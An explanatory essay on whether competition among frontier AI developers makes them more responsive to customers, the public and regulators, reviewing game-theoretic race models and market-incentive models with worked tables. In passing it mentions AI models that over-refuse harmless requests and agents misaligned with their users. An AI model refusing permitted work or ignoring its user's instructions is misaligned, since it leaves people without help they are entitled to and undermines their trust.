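# Whether competition among AI developers makes them more responsive to public and regulatory demands

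## What competition and responsiveness mean for AI developers

A few companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They compete for customers, researchers, chips and investment. Customers want lower prices from them, regulators want tests and incident reports, and some of the public want slower or safer releases. People who work on AI governance disagree about whether competition makes these companies more willing to meet such demands. They disagree mostly about how the leading developer, the company with the most capable model at a given time, behaves when it has more rivals or when its rivals are closer behind.

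Whether competition makes AI developers more responsive depends on what outsiders demand and whether they can tell if they are getting it. Customers see a price cut immediately, and a developer that refuses to match it loses business. Hardly anyone outside a company can tell whether it spent two weeks or ten testing a model, so a developer that cuts testing short may lose nothing and release the model sooner. There is therefore good reason to expect competition to lower prices, but much less reason to expect it to lengthen testing. No study appears to have directly measured how the number of AI developers affects their responsiveness. The available evidence is indirect and comes from formal models, laboratory experiments, studies of other industries, and the short record of the AI companies.

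### Responsiveness, and who demands what

Responsiveness is how far and how fast a developer changes its conduct because an outside party demands it. Good conduct that a developer chooses for its own reasons does not count. In 2026, for example, Meta delayed the release of its Muse AI agent to strengthen its security. Thomas (2026), in *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*, quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on the delay: "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would." If we take him at his word, Meta showed good safety conduct but no responsiveness. However, Zuckerberg also called the delay right "for people and for us", and "for us" may well include avoiding the lawsuits and lost customers that Meta expected. The distinction is therefore harder to draw when a company may be acting because it expects complaints.

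Responsiveness isn't always good for the public either. Customers dislike a model that refuses harmless requests, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Claude Fable 5.2, its top model of November 2026, blocks about 55% fewer legitimate requests than the model before it. If Anthropic did this by making its filter more precise, customers benefited without harm to anyone else. But a developer could reach a similar figure by loosening its filter, which would also put people who aren't its customers at risk.

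Customers are only one of the groups that make demands. The wider public includes people who never use a model but live with its effects, and it acts mostly through the press, the courts and elections. Employees can put pressure on a company much as customers do, for example when a researcher threatens to resign. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, note that staff at technology companies have already shown how much they care about the social effects of what they build. Investors supply capital and usually want growth. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, warn that the stakes Microsoft and Google hold in OpenAI and Anthropic may weaken the priority those two developers say they give to safety. Regulators can give orders and impose fines. Governments that buy AI are also customers,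 and they can change the rules.

What these groups ask for falls under four outcomes, and evidence about one of them is poor evidence about the others.

Efficiency means low prices and good products for the money. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic cut the price of its top model from $10 to $8 per million input tokens and from $50 to $40 per million output tokens (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Eight days later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at the same $8 and $40. Its earlier GPT-6 Astra cost $10 and $50, according to the price table in *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking of models by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The timing fits price competition but does not prove that OpenAI was matching Anthropic.

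Safety conduct is what a developer does to limit harm: testing models, adding safeguards, delaying releases, and committing staff and computing power to this work. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several companies that released models with extra safeguards in 2025 after their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

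Transparency is what a developer tells outsiders about its models, tests, incidents and practices. In November 2026 OpenAI published an internal measure of how well each generation of its base models predicts the next word. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter on the industry, says frontier developers rarely share this measure. He adds that OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that outsiders cannot use it to compare companies, because each developer computes it on its own data.

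Compliance means doing what a law, a regulator or a signed commitment requires. In July 2023, a group of frontier developers signed White House-backed voluntary commitments that included technical collaboration on safety. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft then set up an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, for that purpose. Anyone can check whether a forum exists, but it is harder to check whether developers keep their promises about internal testing. Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management was still voluntary in early 2026, although a few jurisdictions were beginning to turn some practices into law.

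### Four measures of competition

"More competition" is just as vague. It can mean more developers, easier entry for newcomers, or a smaller lead (the gap in time or capability between the leading developer and its nearest rival). It can also mean a larger first-mover advantage, the extra profit or market share that goes to whoever deploys first, since a larger advantage gives every developer more reason to hurry.

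The number of developers, the size of the leader's lead, the value of being first and the ease of entry can change independently. Suppose a market has three developers, and the leader is six months ahead of one rival and seven months ahead of the other. The two followers then merge, pool their chips and cut the gap to one month. The market is now less competitive by number of firms but much more competitive by size of lead, and the leader has more reason to rush a release. If a common technical standard then lets customers move their software from one model to another in an afternoon, the lead is still one month, but being first is worth less because customers no longer stay with the developer they started with. A costly licence for newcomers would make entry harder without immediately changing the lead.

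Askell and colleagues give reasons to think that the size of the leader's lead and the first-mover advantage matter more for safety than the number of competitors. They note that in a race with no finish line, a front-runner has less incentive to trade safety for speed the further ahead it is. The first-mover advantage comes from patents and trade secrets, customers' difficulty in switching, and early access to scarce chips, data and talent. But latecomers can copy the leader's research, and they enter with a clearer view of the market and of how regulators will treat the product. In some industries latecomers do better on balance. If that holds for AI, developers gain less from speed and have less reason to cut corners to get it.

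Vipra and Korinek found strong barriers to entry at the frontier. Training a leading model costs a great deal but serving one more customer costs little, which favours whichever developer already has the most customers. They expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, with perhaps one producer or a handful, and expected intense competition among less capable models.

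### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman described two options for a dissatisfied customer: exit, which means leaving, and voice, which means complaining in the hope that the seller will improve. Competition makes exit possible, and it also gives sellers more reason to respond to complaints, because the customers who complain could leave. Vipra and Korinek similarly argue that companies have less incentive to invest in quality, including privacy safeguards, if customers cannot easily move to a competitor.

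There are limits to how responsive competition makes developers. A company learns from departing customers only about problems that customers notice and mind. People harmed by a product they never bought can't respond by switching to a competitor. Departures can also reduce the number of complaints a company hears, because the customers who care most may be the first to go. Askell and colleagues point out that AI developers can generally relocate with ease, so a country that regulates alone may have to compete with other countries to host them.

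### The frontier market in late 2026

How much exit is there in practice? According to Parekh, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra both scored about 174 in late November 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Google was not far behind. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put its Gemini 4 Argon at 166 in October, the closest Google had come to the frontier since February, and Google has since released three more Gemini 4 models.

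Models now hold the lead for less time. GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year from March 2023, and no model since has stayed there much longer than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes at the top since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. That count includes cases where a company's new model replaced its own earlier one. Globaia, a dashboard that draws on Epoch's data, counts 12 times that the lead has passed from one company to another since GPT-4's release.

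Which developer leads also depends on the measure, so a software firm and a mathematics department could correctly name different leaders. On Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers, Google held the top two places in mid-November, and the ranking that IT之家 published had no OpenAI model in the overall top ten. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the earlier GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index as a whole but behind it on programming.

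Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. In the first months of 2026, the best of these models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. The gap in cybersecurity was wider, at six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that Chinese developers, who have never held the top of the index, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. So a customer who can accept capabilities from last summer has many developers to choose from, while one who needs the best has two or three. So far, the market looks more like Vipra and Korinek's handful of producers than their single producer.

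### The dispute over what competition does

Askell and colleagues, all three of whom worked at OpenAI when they wrote, argue that the usual incentives to make products safe (customer demand, legal liability and regulation) are weaker for AI. Buyers cannot judge the safety of a complex model, just as they cannot judge the safety of aviation software, and regulators struggle to judge it too. Much of the harm would fall on people who are not customers. A catastrophe could also cost more than any company or insurer can pay, so liability gives companies little incentive to prevent the worst cases.

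To these weak incentives they add a race in which coming first pays better than coming second. Responsible development takes time and money. If one company trims its testing, it improves its own expected place and worsens everybody else's, so the others have a reason to trim as well. When all have done so, they stand roughly where they would have stood anyway, but with riskier systems. This is a race to the bottom, and Askell and colleagues class it as a collective action problem: every company would be better off if all held back, and each expects to gain by not holding back. (Formal race models try to work out how far the cutting goes.)

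Askell and colleagues compare a race on safety with a price war. Both are collective action problems for the companies involved, but the public mostly benefits from a price war because the companies sacrifice their own margins, whereas in a race on safety they fail to protect other people. Askell and colleagues therefore propose that companies cooperate only on maintaining an acceptable level of safety work and keep competing over research and products. They expect this to be easier where developers trust one another, where all gain from cooperation and all suffer if it fails, and where a company loses little if a rival cheats and gains little by cheating itself.

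One objection is that drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues answer that regulation and liability already make those companies pay for their failures, which raises the "bottom" to a tolerable level. I find this persuasive, but it also means that the damage comes from competition combined with weak rules, not from competition alone. Their analysis is also limited to pessimistic scenarios with at least a moderate first-mover advantage, and they do not claim that AI has one. The short leads of 2026 do not settle whether it does. A seven-week lead is less valuable than a year's lead, but a developer with a rival seven weeks behind may lose its entire lead if it delays two months for testing.

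Vipra and Korinek see some reasons to think that fewer developers would be safer. With little competition, a responsible developer could go slowly, society would have time to write rules, and regulators would have fewer companies to watch. Monopolies tend to sell too little at too high a price, but even that might help if each sale carries some risk to others. But monopoly profits would also pay for larger models sooner, a flaw in one dominant model could spread through the whole economy, and a very rich developer would be better placed to bend regulation to its own interests (regulatory capture). Vipra and Korinek conclude that regulators should keep the market open to challengers and also hold the leading developers to high standards, much as governments do with public utilities.

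Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) asks what would happen if all Western work on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental tasks) went into a single project. Racing between Western companies would fall, but the research group doubts it would fall by much compared with a world of several well-regulated projects, partly because competition can also start a race to the top. Rivals examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look more responsible, and build safer products "to the extent that consumers desire this and can tell the difference". A single project would lose all of that, along with most of the outsiders who have both the expertise to expose malpractice and a reason to do it. A government could write checks and balances into the project's charter, but a later government could drop them more easily because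 they would depend on policy rather than commercial survival.

It is unclear how a single project would affect the race with China. Pooling computing power might widen the American lead and leave more room to slow down later, or it might provoke China into speeding up. Forethought's best guess is that a single project would be worse because it would concentrate power, but it has little confidence in that guess and calls its paper a rough research note.

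*'AI 안전' 놓고 갈린 빅테크⋯경쟁사끼리도 손잡았다* (정, 2026) reports that by September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google favoured common standards and more outside evaluation, while Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia preferred company discretion and market competition. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for antitrust permission so that rivals could agree on a slower pace, which is close to what Askell and colleagues had in mind. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, replied in effect that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new regulation.

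Zuckerberg argues that competition and liability already give developers the incentive to address misalignment. "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them", he wrote in a post that Hindustan Times' *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom* reproduces, and he expects any developer that neglects the problem to fall behind. This seems right for an agent that ignores its user's instructions, because the user will notice and can switch to another. It is much less convincing for an agent that does exactly what its user asks and harms somebody else, or for a flaw that stays hidden until after release. In those cases the argument rests on liability alone, and the limits that Askell and colleagues describe apply in full. The Muse delay, which Zuckerberg offers as his example, shows that a developer with close rivals can choose to wait, but it is weak evidence that the rivals were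 the reason for the delay.

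## Models of a race: how the number of developers affects safety

A race model represents competition among developers as a few choices and payoffs. Researchers use it to work out what each developer would do if it pursued its own interests and expected its rivals to do the same. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own. Such a model can show under what conditions an extra rival would make AI more or less dangerous, but it cannot measure how careful a real company is.

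Four models give conflicting predictions about how additional developers affect safety, measured by how much care developers take or how long they wait before deploying. None includes customer complaints or public objections, so the models predict responsiveness only where an outside demand takes the form of liability for harm or a binding rule.

### What rivals know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so precautions hold a team back. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers never finish, so their precautions make no difference.

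A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The ceiling on skill, µ, sets how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. At µ = 1, a team that drops every precaution gains as much as the whole gap in skill between the weakest and strongest possible teams, and at µ = 5 it gains a fifth of that gap.

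In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. If a team lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning, compared with losing to an equally careful rival, is worth *s* × *e*. The team's own AI also becomes riskier by ε, but this matters only if the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/*n*. The team stops cutting safety when the expected gain equals the expected loss, at *se*/µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ/(*en*), or complete safety if the result is above 1. With *e* and µ both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half and five teams choose one fifth, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

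An extra team can lower the danger if each team knows its own capability but not the others'. A strong team expects to win even if it takes precautions, while a weak team has a chance only if it cuts corners. Adding a team makes every team of a given capability less careful, but it also makes a weak and careless team less likely to come first, because a larger field is more likely to include a strong team. When capability matters a great deal in deciding who wins, the second effect is larger and the danger falls.

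If every team knows every team's capability, the strongest team always wins and has to worry only about the runner-up, which trails it in capability by ∆. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below *s* − ∆, and winning is then worth about *s* − ∆ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up prefers to stay behind as long as *s* is no higher than ∆/*e*, so the leader chooses that level of safety, or complete safety if its lead is large enough. Adding teams always raises the danger in this case because it tends to narrow the gap between the top two.

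With enmity at 0.5, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 5 | Five teams, µ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

Extra teams reduce the danger only when skill matters much more than cutting corners on safety and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, the danger is small with or without them. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging teams to merge, and see a use for splitting them only in very specific situations.

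That advice calls for some care because, in their own formula, the leader's safety level when capabilities are public is ∆/*e*, which does not depend on the number of teams. Extra rivals matter only because they usually shrink the lead, which supports the view of Askell and colleagues that the size of the lead matters more than the number of competitors. The model also leaves out mergers in which two followers pool their chips and narrow the leader's advantage, because it assumes that a merger removes a team without making the merged team any stronger.

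Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability. This result depends partly on the extreme assumption that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead, which gives teams that know they are level a strong reason to cut corners. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let chance affect who wins, and found that races are usually more dangerous the more reliably a small lead brings victory. Information about rivals can make a race safer or more dangerous, because teams compete less when they learn they are far apart and harder when they learn they are close. If luck matters enough, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge. Public rankings have made the AI market of 2026 much more like the public case than it was in 2013,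 although they cover released models and not those still in training.

### Dividing resources between speed and safety

In that model, the only drawback of safety is that a team loses ground in the race. Real developers also have limited resources, so researchers and chips used for safety are not available for building the next model. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), includes this constraint. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI brings "doom" but delays its arrival.

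They then model what they call fragmentation, in which more firms share the same total resources. Each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed, and AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. This comparison fits a market where a fixed stock of chips and researchers is spread over more companies, but it fits less well when a newcomer brings in chips and researchers that would otherwise have been used for something else.

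As the number of firms grows and each becomes less careful, success becomes worth less to the firm that achieves it. At a critical number of firms, the expected value of success falls to zero. Beyond that number, firms keep racing even though success would, on average, leave the winner worse off.

A made-up example shows how this can be rational. Suppose a firm values being first to a safe AGI at 1 and doom at −4, and AGI built under current pressure has a 30% chance of causing doom. Winning then has an expected value of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, so the firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if it drops out and a rival builds AGI, it misses the benefit and still faces the risk, for an expected value of −1.2. Racing with an even chance of winning has an expected value of −0.85, so the firm does better by racing than by dropping out.

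Dziuda gives the same reason in the Harris School of Public Policy's account of the paper (2026), saying that a catastrophe affects a firm whether or not it takes part, so the firm may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result about when to deploy. The catastrophe affects every player's payoff in the same way, so it cancels out of the condition that determines the timing, and even a much larger catastrophe would not deter anyone.

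This reasoning is weaker when a firm's own entry adds noticeably to the danger. If the firm in the example raised the chance of doom from 30% to 40% by joining, its expected payoff would be −1.3 from racing and −1.2 from staying out, so it should stay out. A developer that says "someone else will build it anyway" is therefore making a factual claim that its own participation matters little, which is more plausible for the tenth developer than for the second.

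More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on the critical market size. They make AGI safer in a market below that size and more dangerous in a market above it. This is probably because a firm that expects to gain from success spends part of any extra money on protecting that gain. A firm for which success has negative expected value is racing mainly to keep its rivals from winning, and extra money makes it faster. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce safety in a market with few developers and improve it in a crowded one. Dziuda suggests combining policies that limit the number of competitors with support for those that remain, but that is hard to apply without knowing whether the present market is above or below the critical size.

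The model also explains why a developer might ask for regulation. A rule that binds everyone would ease the collective action problem that Askell and colleagues describe. Bueno de Mesquita says in the Harris account that calls for common rules need not be purely public-minded. On this reading, Dario Amodei's request for antitrust permission to agree on a slower pace could be both sincere and good for Anthropic. The request would not count as responsiveness, since Anthropic would be asking for something it already wanted. A rule might still make the industry do more of what the public demands, because it would also bind developers that would not slow down voluntarily.

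A firm can get part of the same benefit without a regulator if it can convincingly commit to going slower, because its rivals then have less reason to hurry. A public project that puts safety before speed could have a similar effect on private firms. In that case an additional developer would lower the risk, so a newcomer's effect depends partly on its goals.

### When the least careful developer sets the risk

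In the model in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), having more than one developer is dangerous, but having two is worse than having ten. This conclusion looks like the opposite of the one in the paper Polborn later wrote with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda.

Each of *N* developers decides how loosely to restrict its technology. For an AI system, the looseness *x* could be the range of things the system may do on its own. A looser system is stronger, but past some unknown threshold it causes a catastrophe for everyone, so the loosest system determines whether this happens. If nobody crosses the threshold, the developers compete for a prize, and each one's chance of winning is its *x*^α divided by the sum of everybody's *x*^α. The exponent α measures how decisive strength is. When α is near zero, everyone has about the same chance, and when it is very high, the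 strongest developer almost always wins.

The payoff is −1 for a catastrophe, 0 for surviving without the prize, and π for winning it. For a developer with π = 0.5, a catastrophe is therefore twice as bad as winning is good.

The developer with the loosest restrictions sets the risk for everyone. A developer with tighter restrictions gives up part of its chance of winning without reducing that risk, so it loosens them to match its loosest rival. Every developer reasons this way, and all end up equally loose, even if some fear a catastrophe much more than others. The developer with the highest π is the first to want to loosen further. Because the others match it, this most reckless developer determines how much care they all take.

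Whether that developer goes further depends on a pressure term:

[(*N* − 1)/*N*²] × [π/(1 + π/*N*)] × α

A higher value means more pressure towards recklessness. The first bracket reflects how much slightly loosening restrictions improves the developer's chance of winning, and it shrinks as rivals are added beyond the second. The second bracket compares the prize with what the developer would lose in a catastrophe, including its expected share of the prize. Restrictions can hold at a given level only if loosening them by 1% would reduce everyone's chance of survival by at least this value as a percentage. At a pressure of 0.1, for example, the reduction must be at least 0.1%.

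With π = 0.5 and α = 1, the calculation for two developers is 1/4 × 0.5/1.25 × 1 = 0.100. The right-hand column below uses Polborn's simplest example, in which the chance of catastrophe rises in proportion to looseness. In the safest equilibrium, that chance equals the pressure divided by one plus the pressure, provided that complete looseness would carry a higher chance.

| Developers | Pressure term | Chance of catastrophe |
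|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.100 | 9.1% |
| 3 | 0.095 | 8.7% |
| 5 | 0.073 | 6.8% |
| 10 | 0.043 | 4.1% |

The model starts at two developers, and the row for one applies its formula to that case. A lone developer has no reason to take any risk because it has nobody to beat. Adding a second developer creates all of the pressure to take risks, and each one after that slightly reduces it. This is because a slight loosening of safety is less likely to win the race against nine rivals than against one, while a catastrophe that wipes out all the developers means each loses everything, however many there are. With ordinary pollution, by contrast, each polluter bears a smaller share of the damage as the number of polluters grows, so each pollutes more.

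The small numbers in the table depend on α = 1. If strength is much more decisive, with α = 30, two developers face a 42% chance of catastrophe even if they value the prize at only a tenth of the loss. Polborn shows that for any prize worth having, however small, there is some level of decisiveness at which every developer drops all restrictions.

Polborn proves that risk falls as the number of developers grows beyond two, provided π is no greater than 1. He considers this a mild condition, since a developer at π = 1 would accept an even gamble between winning and catastrophe. It is mild if the catastrophe is human extinction, but he also applies the model to lesser disasters, where a company may accept worse odds. The worst that can happen to a company is bankruptcy, and the prize could be worth several times the company's current value. At π = 10, the pressure rises until there are four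 developers and then falls.

The other condition is that newcomers are no more reckless than the developers already in the race. Two developers with π = 0.2 produce a pressure of 0.045. If a third joins with π = 0.5, the pressure more than doubles, to 0.095, because all three now follow the newcomer. As more developers enter, the chance that at least one wants very badly to win increases. This effect could easily outweigh the small reductions in the table.

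Polborn's model also has more than one equilibrium. If everyone else has dropped all restrictions, a developer gains nothing by keeping its own, so complete recklessness is always an equilibrium. Polborn's results about *N* describe the safest equilibrium, and he gives reasons to think developers would coordinate on it.

If Polborn is right about where the risk comes from, public pressure on a careful developer achieves little by itself. The developer may do everything the public asks and fall behind its competitors, while the risk stays at the level set by the least careful of them.

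### Deploying now or waiting

Developers also choose when to release a product, and they may learn from whoever releases first. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models this with two firms and two periods. Each firm has an AI system that may be unsafe. In the first period, it can deploy the system or hold it back for beta testing. Testing gives an imperfect indication of whether the system is safe, while deployment gives a definite answer. A safe system earns profits and benefits consumers, but an unsafe one causes a catastrophe, and the firm pays for only part of the harm. The firm can then withdraw the system to prevent further harm in the second period.

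The firms' choices also depend on first-mover advantage and correlated risk. In this model, the first mover gets a larger market share in the second period, and a flaw in one firm's system makes a flaw in the other's more likely because developers use similar methods.

Choi and colleagues assume that deploying an untested system loses money on average in the first period. A firm would therefore deploy one only to find out whether it is safe or to get ahead of its rival. They compare the choices of two competing firms with the choices the same firms would make if they maximised their joint profit.

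If beta testing is perfect, the two firms learn nothing from early deployment and would jointly do best to wait. Each may still deploy early to avoid losing market share. This race to the bottom in timing is more likely when the first-mover advantage is larger. It is also more likely when the safety of the two systems is more highly correlated, because a head start takes customers from a rival only if the rival also turns out to have a safe product to sell, which is more likely when the systems tend to be safe or unsafe together.

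Competition can also make firms too slow to deploy. Suppose that the two systems share all their flaws and that beta testing is poor. Each firm can then learn everything it needs to know from the other's release, without taking the risk itself. Each would therefore like its rival to go first, and perhaps neither deploys, even where joint profit would be highest if both did. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, and outsiders could mistake it for caution.

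As the probability that a system is unsafe rises, the outcome changes from a race to the bottom to insufficient entry, and finally to no early deployment, because the risk is too high even for a firm without a rival. Sometimes waiting and racing are both equilibria, and each firm races only because it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues attribute such races to "fear of missing out". They arise when a firm would learn more from beta testing than from watching its rival, because once the rival has deployed, the firm would learn little by waiting and could lose market share.

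This model represents outside demands as liability, and the right amount is less than full compensation. For a single firm, private and public interests coincide when the share of the harm the firm pays for equals its profit as a share of the total benefit to itself and consumers. If consumers gain three dollars for every dollar of profit, the firm receives a quarter of the benefit and should pay for a quarter of the harm. If it had to pay for all of the harm, it would hold back products that are worth having.

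With a second firm, liability set at that level may no longer be enough, because a firm that would have waited when it was alone may deploy early to beat a rival. This is the closest any of the four models comes to a result about responsiveness, and it counts against competition, because the same legal demand produces less restraint. Choi and colleagues would like to reduce first-mover advantages and make AI systems less alike, but they doubt that governments have good tools for either. They see this as a case for regulating risky deployments directly, as the EU AI Act does.

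### Why the models disagree

The sharpest disagreement is between Armstrong and colleagues, who find that more teams usually mean more danger, and Polborn, who finds that adding a third developer, and each one after that, reduces it. Their results differ because their models make different assumptions about what happens when a developer cuts corners and loses.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a careless team that loses harms nobody. With ten equally matched teams that do not know their capabilities, a team suffers from its own carelessness only in the one case in ten where it wins, but it gains as much from a small cut in safety as it would with two teams. Adding teams therefore lowers the risk a team takes by being reckless without lowering the gain. In Polborn's model, a careless loser can destroy everyone, including itself. Adding developers barely changes the risk from recklessness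 but reduces the gain, because one more small step is less likely to decide the contest.

Polborn's assumption that losers can also do harm seems to fit present AI systems better. The other assumption fits a race to a single decisive system that ends all other projects, but today several developers have powerful models in use at the same time, and the third-place model can help with a cyberattack, just as the leading one can. Polborn's conclusion about the number of developers, however, also requires that the prize be smaller than the loss and that newcomers be no more reckless than the other developers.

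Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model is closer to Armstrong and colleagues' because its firms also race to arrive first. Its firms also share a fixed pool of resources, so when there are more of them, each has less to spend and puts a larger share of it into speed. In Polborn's model, restrictions cost no money and a newcomer takes no resources from the others. The two conclusions are therefore compatible. Splitting one well-funded developer into five could raise the risk even if the arrival of four new developers with their own funds would lower it.

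Whether developers can react to one another can matter as much as how many there are. In the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Polborn, developers choose once, so no one can respond to a rival that slows down. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms keep advancing a dangerous technology until each decides to stop for good. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that both are rational, the race always ends by the point where a firm would not want to continue even if its rival stood still. A firm can stop first at that point because it knows that its rival will see this and stop too. The argument also works for more than two firms.

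The limit fails if a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. Each firm then wants to be the second to stop, and if detection is slow enough, both may continue until disaster. The same happens if each firm thinks its rival is too likely to be a type that will never stop. Armstrong and colleagues found that information about capability made a race more dangerous. Information about whether a rival has stopped mostly makes the race safer, although Fudenberg and Koh find that faster detection can also tempt a firm to wait for proof before it stops. This gives regulators a reason to verify pauses, however many developers there are.

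The models' results are much more consistent on how the value of a small advantage affects safety than on how the number of rivals does. Armstrong and colleagues find less danger when cutting corners gains a developer little ground. Polborn finds less when strength is less decisive, and Choi and colleagues find fewer premature releases when the first-mover advantage is smaller. The number of developers has a clear effect mainly when a lone developer gets its first serious rival, and the AI market passed that point some time ago. With two or three companies already near the frontier, the models give no firm reason to expect that one more or one fewer would by itself make the leading developer safer.

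| Model | What developers choose | Whose failure causes the disaster | Effect of more developers | Where an outside demand enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | How much safety to trade for speed | The winner's | Usually more danger; less if capability is private and skill matters much more than corner-cutting | Nowhere |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | How to divide limited resources between speed and safety | That of the firm that reaches AGI | More danger when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms | Common rules, limits on resources, a cautious public project |
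| Polborn | How loosely to restrict the technology | The least careful developer's | Two are the worst case if the prize is no greater than the loss; later entrants lower the risk unless they are more reckless | Nowhere |
| Choi and colleagues | Whether to deploy now or test first | That of any firm that deploys an unsafe system | A second firm can cause premature deployment or too much waiting; the model has no third firm | Liability for part of the harm, direct regulation |

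## Models of outside pressure: customers, disclosure, regulators and lobbying

Race models leave out almost everyone who makes demands on a developer. Economists have studied these groups in other models, mostly of ordinary businesses such as water companies and hospitals. In these models, customers leave, activists organise boycotts, regulators seek information, and firms lobby to change what regulators want. An extra rival strengthens some of these pressures and weakens others, so competition could make a developer more responsive to its customers but less responsive to everyone else.

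### Customers who can leave

Competition rewards a firm for quality that its customers can see and will pay for. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $2 per customer and saves each customer $5 worth of trouble. A developer with close rivals can hardly leave it out, because a rival could add it, charge $3 more and still offer the better deal. Now suppose the $5 benefit goes to strangers instead of customers. A developer without rivals could add the safeguard and keep most of its business. But if a developer with close rivals raises its price by $2 to pay for it, customers can get the same service for less elsewhere.

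Customers discover some faults only after a while. A law firm might need a year to notice that a model makes subtle mistakes in contracts. A developer has reason to prevent such faults as long as the future profit from a satisfied customer exceeds the saving from cutting corners. Competition makes it easier for disappointed customers to leave, but it can also weaken this incentive by reducing the profit from each customer. If a developer makes a profit of $10 a year from each customer and expects to keep them for five years, it will not risk losing that $50 (ignoring interest) to save $15. If new rivals push the profit down to $2 a year, it risks only $10, and cutting corners becomes profitable.

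*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to AI. It describes a market in which one company provides a language model and several others build competing products on it. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies that use the same chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency, not the provider, loses reputation or pays a fine. Both the provider and the agencies can make accidents rarer by paying for more safety training data. The provider's data help every agency, but an agency's own data fit its business better.

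The provider first decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each agency over the fee for using the model. The agencies then decide how much safety work to add, and finally compete for travellers. At each stage, everyone maximises profit and anticipates the later stages.

Tsoy finds that competing agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can sell more, but some of its extra sales are taken from other agencies, so they benefit the agency without adding to the industry's total sales.

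Tsoy's formulas can be used to compare markets of different sizes. In the table, 100 is the safety level that each firm would choose in a market with two competing firms. The table assumes that the firms sell close substitutes (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1) and that doubling the safety data halves the cost of avoidable accidents.

| Downstream firms | Safety level each firm aims for | Level that would maximise industry profit |
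|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 77 |
| 5 | 80 | 42 |
| 10 | 62 | 24 |

As competition grows, each firm aims for a lower level of safety, because a firm with a smaller market share and a thinner margin gains less from preventing accidents. The gap between the columns widens, which looks like a race to the top, but on these figures someone who only wanted safer chatbots would prefer two firms to ten. Exceeding the level that is most profitable for the industry is also a weak standard. Tsoy shows that competing firms can exceed the level that is best for firms and consumers together, but that comparison leaves out the harm accidents do to consumers.

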